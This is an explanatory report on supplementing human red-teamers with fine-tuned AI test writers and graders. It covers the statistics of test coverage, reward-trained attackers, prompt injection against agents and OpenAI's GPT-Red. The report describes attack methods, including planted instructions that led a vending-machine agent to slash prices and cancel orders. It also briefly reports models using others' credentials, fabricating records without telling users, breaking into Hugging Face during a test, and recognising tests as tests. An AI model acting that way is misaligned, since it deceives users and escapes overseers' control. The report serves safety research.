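# Using fine-tuned AI testers to supplement human testers of general-purpose AI models

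## The proposal to put AI testers beside human testers

A general-purpose language model is a program that takes in text and produces text for many kinds of task, such as summarising contracts, answering patients' questions or writing software. Developers test a new model before they release it, and at first they relied mostly on people who tried to make it go wrong. Models can now do far more than those people have time to check, so developers have begun to give parts of the work to AI testers, which are language models that examine other language models. Some AI testers are ordinary models given instructions, and others have had extra training for the job.

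### The parts of a test

A test of a language model has an input, an answer from the tested model, and a verdict on that answer. The tested model can be the model itself or a product built on it. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a customer assistant on a general-purpose model. A tester asks the assistant about taking two medicines together, and a pharmacist decides whether its reply is right. The reply must come from the tested model, but the question and the verdict can come from a person or another model.

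A *test writer* is an AI tester that produces questions to bring out failures. It can write thousands of questions in the time a pharmacist needs for a few dozen. A *user simulator* plays an ordinary customer over several turns. It bases each new message on the last reply, so it can reach failures that only show up late in a conversation.

A *grader* takes over the judging. It reads the answer and returns a pass or fail, a score or a label. Research papers often call this "LLM-as-a-judge". In its published safety evaluations, for instance, OpenAI sends its models requests for harmful content and uses an "autograder" to check whether the answers violate company policy.

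An AI test writer that keeps asking the same sort of question will miss failures, and the results won't show that any were missed. An AI grader's mistakes can make the failure count too high or too low.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest AI tester is a prompted model, which is a general model given instructions for the task. The instructions might describe the pharmacy, the kind of mistake to look for and the form the verdict should take. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set by earlier training, and a prompt doesn't change them.

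Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on material for one job. One way is to train on examples that pair inputs with the right outputs. These might be a few thousand replies with pharmacists' verdicts on them, and training adjusts the weights until the model's own verdicts come close to the pharmacists'. The other way is to use rewards, which don't require anyone to supply the right output. The model makes an attempt, a rule scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Rewards suit models that write test questions, because nobody knows in advance which question will cause a failure, but each question can be scored on whether it caused one.

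OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives an example that combines a prompted model with a fine-tuned one. The prompted model, a version of GPT-4, brainstorms kinds of illicit advice that ChatGPT ought to refuse to give. OpenAI then trains a separate model to elicit each kind from ChatGPT. The reward combines the output of the company's moderation models, a rule-based score for the specific advice, and a bonus for attempts that differ from earlier ones. OpenAI includes the bonus because earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that did not work. If the graders used in the reward misjudge what counts as a success, the fine-tuned model learns to produce the wrong thing. OpenAI has since trained a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, by having it play against other models, as MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes.

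### What human testers do

Much of the human testing is called red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. OpenAI has brought in outsiders to do this since early 2022, when it was preparing the image generator DALL·E 2. The GPT-4 testers listed by the Financial Times (2023) included a Kenyan lawyer, a computational chemist and a community college writing teacher.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a campaign as starting with a threat model, the list of harms, attackers and settings that the test should cover. For each area, the staff try to state who might suffer what harm, and from whom. They use the answers to decide whom to recruit. The priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while those for DALL·E 3 focused more on misinformation and bias in images.

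Next the company picks a version of the model. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, though the findings may be out of date by release. Testing a later one shows whether the safeguards hold. The testers then get an interface and instructions, which may assign them a domain or leave them free to explore. They record each prompt and output, the category of the problem, how serious it is and how they decided that. Finally, someone reviews the records to decide whether each example breaks an existing policy or whether the policy needs to change.

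So the testers supply both the inputs and a first verdict. They are especially good at finding problems nobody had anticipated. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found cases where the model started imitating the user's voice, and OpenAI later built an automated test for that behaviour.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of human testing. It is slow and expensive, and smaller organisations may not be able to afford it at scale. Testers have to think like attackers and read harmful material, which can harm them psychologically. Models keep changing after release, so findings become outdated. As models improve, testers also need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

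SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Alongside its automated tests, three experts with doctorates spent about 22 hours in total talking with the models, or about seven hours each. They did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards. None of this is unusual, and a reader who learns only that a company "red-teamed" its model can't tell whether the testing took a few hours or several hundred. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) points to significant open questions about what the term means and what role the practice can play in regulation.

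### Time, access and money

Testers have been getting less time for a while. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months but gave the testers of its o3 model only days, according to an April 2025 Financial Times investigation covered in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). In its defence, OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators across the industry often get days rather than weeks, can usually only send inputs and read outputs, and learn little about how the developer built the model. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

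Testers made their fullest complaint in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026, the month OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test. Some said they now got days where they used to get weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and it had a cap on requests that they hit before they could run anything large. Bigger tests also use more computing power.

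Some tests need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws. Each flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have been bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, thinks most of these problems arise because developers give evaluators access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

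Evaluators were still short of time in the autumn. NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), reported that SecureBio had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. A voluntary standard adopted by several evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors", and one of them, Apollo Research, will have four months inside the company. Their access is limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one safety researcher complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

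AI testers would let evaluators get more out of a short testing window, since a model can write and read tests around the clock. But they would probably reach the cap on requests sooner, because they send far more queries than a person does, and they would not help evaluators who can't get access to a model. A developer testing its own model has access and no such cap, so automation probably helps developers more than the outsiders who are meant to check them.

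Some evaluators already have to use AI testers. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI. There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", according to their report, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators rated the agents' judgment and reliability as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

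### The proposal of November 2024

On 21 November 2024 OpenAI released two papers together, the one by Ahmad and colleagues on outside testers and another on training a model to attack ChatGPT. In Will Douglas Heaven's coverage for MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's researchers proposed combining the two approaches. People would hand the failures they find to an AI tester to explore further, and would follow up on the failures an AI tester finds.

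The reasoning is that people can notice new kinds of problem, and a model can turn each one into many variants. OpenAI had already combined the two in its work on DALL·E 3. Human testers, exploring freely, found gaps in how the system handled several kinds of request, including requests for misleading images. OpenAI then used their prompts as seeds for GPT-4 to write many similar ones. A grader built on GPT-4 checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL·E 3 had refused the bad ones or rewritten them enough. This gave OpenAI a test it could easily run again on later versions.

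AI testers have recently been supplying more findings for people to follow up. OpenAI now routinely uses them alongside human testers. Its *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes "auditor agents", AI testers with a large computing budget that alter a task, observe how the tested model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a job and making up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI's staff validate such findings and build fixed tests to fill gaps in the existing ones. For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI combined internal and external testing with re-tests of old weaknesses and new rounds of automated red-teaming.

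The proposal is to supplement human testers, and Ahmad and colleagues expected automation to free them for the areas where they add the most. But a company in a hurry can also use automated tests to justify giving human testers less time, and OpenAI came close to doing this in its 2025 reply to the Financial Times. Whether that is reasonable depends on how good the AI testers are.

Heaven's article also included two objections. One is that a model may be too lenient when a developer uses it to test its own answers or those of a closely related model. The other is that nobody can properly test a general-purpose model, because its possible uses are endless.

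### What kinds of evidence there are

Some of the evidence is theoretical. A mathematical argument can show the most that a grader with a given error rate could contribute, for any model that meets the argument's assumptions, but it does not give an actual grader's error rate.

Researchers have to run a fine-tuned tester to see how it compares with an alternative, such as a prompted model or a group of people. In a controlled experiment, they have both test the same model and compare what they find. If the two differ only in training, the researchers can attribute any difference in the results to the training. The finding applies only to the models and failures in the experiment, and models go out of date quickly.

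Agreement studies evaluate only graders. People and a grader judge the same set of answers, and researchers measure how often the grader's verdicts match the people's. This is the most direct evidence on whether a grader can replace human labels (people's verdicts). However, people also disagree with one another, so there is no perfect score to aim at. These studies also can't measure failures that no input brought out.

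Field reports, such as the one from the Hugging Face investigators, show how AI testers perform under real deadlines and on messy material. But most come from companies with an interest in making their own products look good, and they rarely compare the results with what human testers would have found in the same time.

Developers can also check their tests against what happens after release, though few have published such a check. OpenAI researchers did so for four GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million real conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. They took users' conversations with an older model, had the new model rewrite the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where the rate of a problem changed significantly from one model to the next, this method got the direction of change right 92% of the time. The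 standard tests, which mostly use invented or deliberately tricky questions, were right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. When asked, the tested model also recognised the standard tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time.

That is a reason for caution about questions from test writers and user simulators, which are also invented. Invented tests can still be useful, though. In a separate study that OpenAI described in December 2026, models that scored better on a test tended to behave better in real use.

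## What a test of a general-purpose model can and cannot show

The objection that a general-purpose model has too many uses to test came from Andrew Strait, then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. In Heaven's article, he argued that testers can properly test only specific applications. A safe model does not make every product that contains it safe, just as a safe engine does not make every car safe.

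A test of a general-purpose model alone can make a product built on it look better or worse than it is. The pharmacy chain's assistant, for example, consists of the model, the chain's instructions for it, a database of medicines that it can search and perhaps a filter on its replies. If the database lists an outdated dose, the assistant may give wrong advice however good the model is. A filter, on the other hand, might catch the model's mistakes.

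Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, compares models with drugs in NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. Researchers don't test whether a drug is safe across the board. They test it for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. West was responding to Sampura Research, a new nonprofit that plans to build a "judge" combining human and AI verdicts. West's objection applies to any judge, however accurate: "What is it that you're benchmarking if you're not talking about specific use cases?" (A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models.)

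As with a drug, the effect of a model's reply depends on the user. The same advice about a painkiller might be good for one customer and dangerous for another who has kidney disease. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark can measure how often a system gives an accurate answer, but not what people then do with it. To learn whether an AI assistant improves the quality of people's work, researchers have to study people at work.

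### What carries over between uses

Testing the model itself is still useful, because products that use the same model share its weights and many of its faults. If the model wrongly indicates that two medicines are safe to take together, every product that relies on the model's memory for that fact has the same problem. A failure in a test of the model is therefore more likely to apply to its products than a pass is.

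Some reassuring findings may also apply beyond the settings tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in September 2026 that it is very hard to use a test to learn much about settings outside it. But Mallen also thought there was now pretty strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. No test of a single product could establish that, because it is a claim about models in general.

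The other reply to Strait and West is that testing every use separately multiplies the cost. A drug company also knows which illness it is applying to treat, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything customers will do with it. Lawmakers now have to decide how much testing is enough. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law on standards for organisations that verify AI systems. The governor also asked a group of experts whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

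### A dispute over which product the testers tested

Strait's distinction came up in practice just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, using questions that voters really ask. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained an error that could lead someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. For instance, when asked how to vote in one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

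Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, the interface other companies' programs use to send questions to the model. Some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there, so the results might not have applied to the full product. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website in a separate internal study and found the results comparable. That is the right kind of evidence, though outsiders can't easily check an internal study.

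Meta made a similar objection in 2024, after election officials and AI researchers rated more than half of the answers from five models as inaccurate. Those testers had also used APIs, and AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) acknowledged that this is not exactly how people use chatbots. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta said the testers had used a model meant for developers. When Meta put the same questions to its consumer product, most of the replies pointed users to official sources.

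Researchers like APIs because they can send many questions under identical conditions. AI testers need this too, so their results will often be open to the objection that the public product may answer differently. Testers can reduce the problem by putting a sample of the same questions to the public product and publishing both sets of answers. The API results also matter to companies that build on the model, since they may not get the safeguards of the developer's own chatbot.

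The voting test also gives some evidence that results carry over. The researchers found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and that Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. So a chatbot's accuracy on some questions was a useful guide to its accuracy on the others. But all the questions were about elections, so the test can't show how well Claude advises on medicines.

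### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers check one use of a model for one type of error and find no failures in *n* questions. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is above about 30.

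If 300 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. This means that a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%. The same rule applies to drug trials. If none of 1,500 patients has a certain side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 500.

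A 1% failure rate may still be far too high. An assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day could average 100 bad answers a day and still be within that bound. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 2,995 tests without a failure.

The number of tests needed also rises if any of them finds a failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI control policies, gives figures for a weaker standard, showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. This takes 45 tests with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a single failure raises the requirement from about 300 tests to about 470.

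Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that safety benchmarks are informative about common failures and nearly useless for rare ones, whereas some critics have concluded from problems like those above that the benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur compares a risky model with one that fails half as often. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean answers cut the odds that the tested model is the riskier one by a factor of ten. AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests, is big enough for that. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean answers reduce those odds by only 23%. If the riskier model fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000, even 100,000 clean answers would not halve the odds.

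A more skilled tester can get round this limit. In another of Kaur's examples, a red-teaming campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails to break a model, that is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark where the riskier model fails 0.1% of the time. The percentages are only illustrative, but the reasoning matters for AI test writers, because a campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence about whether a model is safe. The usual figure, the share of attacks that succeed, is therefore not enough. Testers also need to know how often the same attacks succeed against a model they have good reason to think is safe.

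### Inputs, repeats and variants

The 3/*n* bound holds only for inputs from the same source as the tests. If the pharmacy's testers write careful full sentences and its customers type fragments with misspelt drug names, the bound covers only the careful sentences. A test writer trained to cause failures makes this problem worse because it looks for questions that customers rarely ask. It can show that a failure exists, but its success rate doesn't estimate how often customers will encounter it. A clean result also provides no evidence about harms missing from the threat model.

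The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question about ibuprofen are much less informative than 300 questions about different medicines, because a model that gets one rewording right will probably get most of them right.

A general-purpose model won't necessarily get every easy question right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Under the most lenient scoring, which counts a family as solved if any of several tries succeeds, all five scored 100%. So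 these models could solve the tasks, but not reliably. For the weakest of the 18, the gap between the lenient and strict scores was 80 percentage points.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes that fall at random, will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. But a company that uses the model for the same task every day also needs it to be right repeatedly. If a pharmacist asks the assistant once whether two medicines are safe to take together and gets the right answer, that doesn't show that the next customer will get it too.

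The percentages don't carry over to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company whose product handles only text would learn more from the results on text questions than from the overall score.

### A thousand cells

Suppose a developer accepts West's argument and tests each use separately. It picks 20 uses, 10 error types and 5 languages, which make 1,000 combinations. One combination might be invented facts in Spanish answers about medicines. With 300 tests for each combination, enough to bound the failure rate at 1%, the developer needs 300,000 verdicts. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of reading, or between five and six years of full-time work for one person. The developer would have to repeat this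 for the next version of the model. SecureBio's three experts spent 22 hours on GPT-5.5, enough for about two of the 1,000 combinations at the same pace.

Even 300,000 tests would be enough only if none of them found a failure. If the true failure rate were 0.1% in every cell, well within the limit, about a quarter of the cells would still show at least one failure in 300 tests and would need more testing.

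If the true rate were exactly 1% in every cell, about 49 of the 1,000 cells would still come out clean by chance. A developer that wants to be 95% confident in all the bounds at once therefore has to set a stricter standard for each. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* suggests the Bonferroni method, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all the bounds. Each cell is then allowed a 0.005% chance of error and needs 986 clean tests, for a total of nearly a million verdicts.

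If the developer could show that the failure rate is the same in all five languages, it could pool them and would need only 60,000 verdicts. Showing this also takes testing, but probably much less than testing every cell in full. The developer can also check one answer for several error types, which reduces the number of answers it has to generate but not the number of verdicts.

A developer with an existing product can also avoid the grid by sampling real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the OpenAI study of 1.3 million conversations by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, so each use appeared about as often as it does in practice. The study did not need a separate set of questions for each kind of failure. Sampling this way largely solves the problem of unrepresentative inputs, at least for uses that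 are already common.

Williams and colleagues left out API and business traffic, so their sample doesn't represent the products that other companies build on the model. A use that makes up one conversation in 10,000 would appear only about 130 times in their 1.3 million conversations, too few to put a 1% upper bound on its failure rate. Some of their forecasts were also badly wrong. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a fault they call "calculator hacking" 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, and the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They were better than that assumption where a rate had changed a lot, which is where a forecast is most useful.

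### Why developers turn to AI testers

Both approaches require far more verdicts than people can give. Williams and colleagues used a version of GPT-5 to grade all their conversations. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of judging a book summary. A person may need hours to read the book first, while a model can do it in seconds. By 2023, AI graders were already making 58% of the evaluations on the platform of LangChain, a company that sells tools for building AI products. AI graders do add to computing costs, since checking each answer separately for three kinds of error takes four model calls instead of one.

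If a grader catches only 80% of failures and finds none in 300 answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.25%. If it catches only half, the bound is 2%. False alarms matter less, because people can check them. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would produce about 3,000 false alarms in 300,000 verdicts. At two minutes each, a person could check those in 100 hours, compared with 10,000 hours to read all the answers. But saving time this way depends on knowing how many failures the grader misses, and people can't learn that by checking only the answers it flags.

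### Narrow uses and defined errors

People have to agree on what counts as a mistake before they can measure a grader's mistakes or remove them through training. Terms are often less precise than they sound. Huyen points out that three popular evaluation tools all score "faithfulness", meaning how closely an answer sticks to the source it was given, but one scores it from 1 to 5, another gives 0 or 1, and the third answers yes or no. The tools also give the grader different instructions, so their scores are not comparable.

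The definition of failure can also change which model looks worse, so buyers who care about different failures would read the same results differently. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts failures in three ways: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while Google's Gemma almost never did. But Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1% of cases, substantially more often than GPT-OSS.

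The election tests also produced very different results. Innovating for the Public Good found at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of all answers. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that a start-up called Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40%. The two groups tested different sets of models and wrote their own questions, so the percentages don't show how much of the difference comes from the chatbots and how much from the tests.

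Errors are easier to define when the use is narrow. Two pharmacists may reasonably disagree about whether a reply is good, but they can look up whether it states a maximum dose above the one in the official leaflet. Their labels on the second question should therefore be consistent enough to fine-tune a grader on. The developer can keep some of the labelled replies out of the training and use them to estimate how many failures the grader misses.

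A clear definition also helps the developer train a test writer. For example, with a rule about doses, the developer can reward the test writer for every question that leads the assistant to overstate a dose.

A tester's measured error rate applies only to the kind of material on which people have checked that tester, just as the 3/*n* bound applies only to one kind of input. One grader may well cover many cells, but if it was trained on English replies about doses, its error rate on Spanish ones is unknown until pharmacists have labelled some of those too.

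## Experiments with models trained to write tests

Since 2022, researchers have trained models to write tests by rewarding them when their tests cause failures. They soon found that the models caused failures, but often the same one thousands of times, and much of the later work has aimed for more variety.

### From prompting to rewards

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced the basic method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They looked for questions that would make a chatbot say something offensive. The chatbot was built on Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion weights, and Gopher also wrote the questions. A much smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on dialogues in which paid testers tried to provoke chatbots, graded the replies.

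The first experiment used prompting alone. Given the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, Gopher wrote half a million different questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. That rate is low, but it amounted to 18,444 failures found without anyone writing a test by hand.

The researchers then put some of the questions that had caused failures into the prompt as examples, and separately fine-tuned Gopher on them. Both methods raised the failure rate by a similar amount, though the fine-tuned model's questions were less varied.

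Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model further, using rewards based on *r*(*x*, *y*), the grader's estimate of the probability that the chatbot's reply *y* to the question *x* was offensive. The aim was to maximise the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) over the questions the model asked.

### Why the tests become repetitive

The average rate of offensive replies is highest when the test writer asks only its best question. Suppose one question gets an offensive reply 90% of the time and a thousand others each get one 80% of the time. Asking all of them equally often scores about 80%, while repeating the best one scores 90%. A developer would much rather know about all 1,001 questions, but the objective doesn't reward finding the others.

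Perez and colleagues tried to prevent this with a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with. The training minimises

α × (drift from the starting model) + (1 − α) × (loss from the reward),

where the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A larger α keeps the test writer closer to its starting point. The reward itself was −log(1 − *r*), which rises steeply as *r* approaches 1.

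If each question has a fixed score *r* and training reaches the exact optimum, the test writer multiplies each question's starting probability by a factor proportional to (1 − *r*)^(−(1 − α)/α). With α = 0.4, a question that scores 0.99 gets a factor about 350 times as large as one that scores 0.5. With α = 0.3, the factor is about 9,200 times as large. Real training doesn't reach the optimum, but the formula helps explain why a slightly weaker penalty can make the tests much more repetitive.

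In the experiment, the test writer with α = 0.3 got offensive replies to more than 40% of its questions, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot responded badly when asked what it would do if it were invisible. Most of the offensive replies therefore came from one weakness, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how many weaknesses the chatbot had. With α = 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as hard for the chatbot as those written by paid human testers.

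Human testers and models still asked different kinds of questions. About 36% of the human testers' questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% for the models trained on rewards and 2.3% for the prompted model. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that human and model testing complement each other. They also used prompts to look for other errors, including bias, and found that the chatbot discussed some groups of people more offensively than others. In another test, the chatbot gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own.

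### Rewarding difference

To reduce the repetition, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split the job into deciding what to look for and finding a way to elicit it. Their paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, is one of the two that OpenAI released in November 2024.

The experiments use goals that a prompted model brainstorms and goals from an existing collection of harmful requests. Each goal comes with its own yes-or-no question for the grader, such as whether a text explains a particular crime in detail. This stops the test-writing model from getting full marks on every goal with the same attack.

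The test writer then makes several attempts at each goal, five in a row during training. Its first attempt has to stay close to a sample request for that goal. Each later one earns more the less it resembles the most similar earlier attempt:

difference = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier attempt).

To measure similarity, Beutel and colleagues convert each attempt into a list of numbers that represents its content. They remove the part that reflects the goal, which leaves mostly style. The total reward multiplies the scores for success, difference and brevity. If the scores were added, the test writer could neglect one and make up the loss on the others.

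The table shows how well several test writers got GPT-4 Turbo to produce harmful content. A variety score near zero means the tests are almost identical.

| How the test writer was made | Successful tests | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reward for success, with an earlier kind of novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
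| Separate goals, without a bonus for difference | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, with the bonus for difference in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method succeeds somewhat less often but produces much more varied tests. But the success column counts any harmful answer, whether or not it matches the goal. When Beutel and colleagues counted only answers that met the specific goal, success fell to 15% without the bonus for difference and 3% with it. Half of the success score in this experiment came from a general moderation model, and the models trained to write tests mostly learned to raise that half of the score, whatever the goal. Listing goals first therefore helped less than the table suggests.

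The method worked better on *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the tested model will read, such as a web page, to make the model do something its user didn't ask for. Here the goal's own question was the only measure of success. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting, and its tests were nearly as varied as the prompted ones. A developer who wants a test writer to cover a list of error types should probably reward it only for the type it was assigned.

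Variety is also hard to measure. Tests produced with the earlier novelty bonus scored higher on variety than those from plain rewards, but looked fairly uniform to a human reader. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that bonuses based on past tests encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training goes on. Results differed a lot between training runs. Beutel and colleagues also see an open problem in the risk of rewarding a test writer for the grader's mistakes.

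### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, is a much larger attempt. It specialises in prompt injection against agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or an inbox to carry out tasks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it through self-play, in which the test writer and the models it attacks learn at the same time.

Each round starts with an ordinary task for the tested model, such as searching the web or fixing some code. The training program picks one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the tested model to leak simulated private data. GPT-Red writes an attempt, tries it on the tested model, looks at the result and revises it. When it submits a final version, automatic checks look for broken rules, such as changes to a file that a real outsider couldn't reach. An attempt that breaks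 a rule earns no reward. Otherwise, the tested model carries on with its task with the planted text in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the goal is met. The tested model is rewarded for resisting and for finishing its task, so it can't do well just by refusing to do anything.

Once the tested model has learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red must find another to keep earning rewards. In a smaller self-play experiment, Wallace and colleagues saw the test writer's success rate dip and then recover each time this happened. Later versions of the test writer also did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the tested model, so it had not lost its old skills.

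Self-play alone did not prevent repetition. In early runs with a single opponent, the test writer often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many opponents with different strengths pushed it to look for the weaknesses of each. Attacks that had worked on one of nine opponents didn't always work when the researchers tried them on the other eight, which suggests that the test writer had tailored them to specific opponents.

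GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reward-based training of one of OpenAI's production models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public contest that were not part of its training, compared with 13% for people. Wallace and colleagues ran the same test with GPT-5.5, prompted but not fine-tuned for the task. With one try per scenario and no chance to practise, it did about as well as people. When it could try its attacks on the tested model first, it did much better, though not as well as GPT-Red. So GPT-Red would have had some of its lead over people without fine-tuning.

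The best evidence that the fine-tuning itself helps comes from a smaller experiment. GPT-Red and the prompted GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios, using the same tools. The researchers ran each tester three times. Both made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red succeeded in more of the harder ones. GPT-Red is GPT-5.5 with further training, so that training is the most likely reason for the difference.

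GPT-Red has also worked outside a laboratory test, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and placing orders. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

Wallace and colleagues list the kinds of test that GPT-Red's training covered much less than others: images, attacks that develop over several turns, and attempts to get forbidden content. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red is weak at multi-turn attacks and limited with images, and OpenAI says that human testers will keep covering both. The multi-turn weakness matters for a product like the pharmacy assistant because its customers ask follow-up questions.

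Some of the successes recorded in training were grading errors. In one case, the tested model was told not to use pictograms or certain symbols, and the programmed check failed it only because it answered in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models often exploited such ambiguous cases. These cases could be a bigger problem in tests for hallucination or bias, which usually take more judgement to grade, than in security tests, where a program can often verify that data has leaked.

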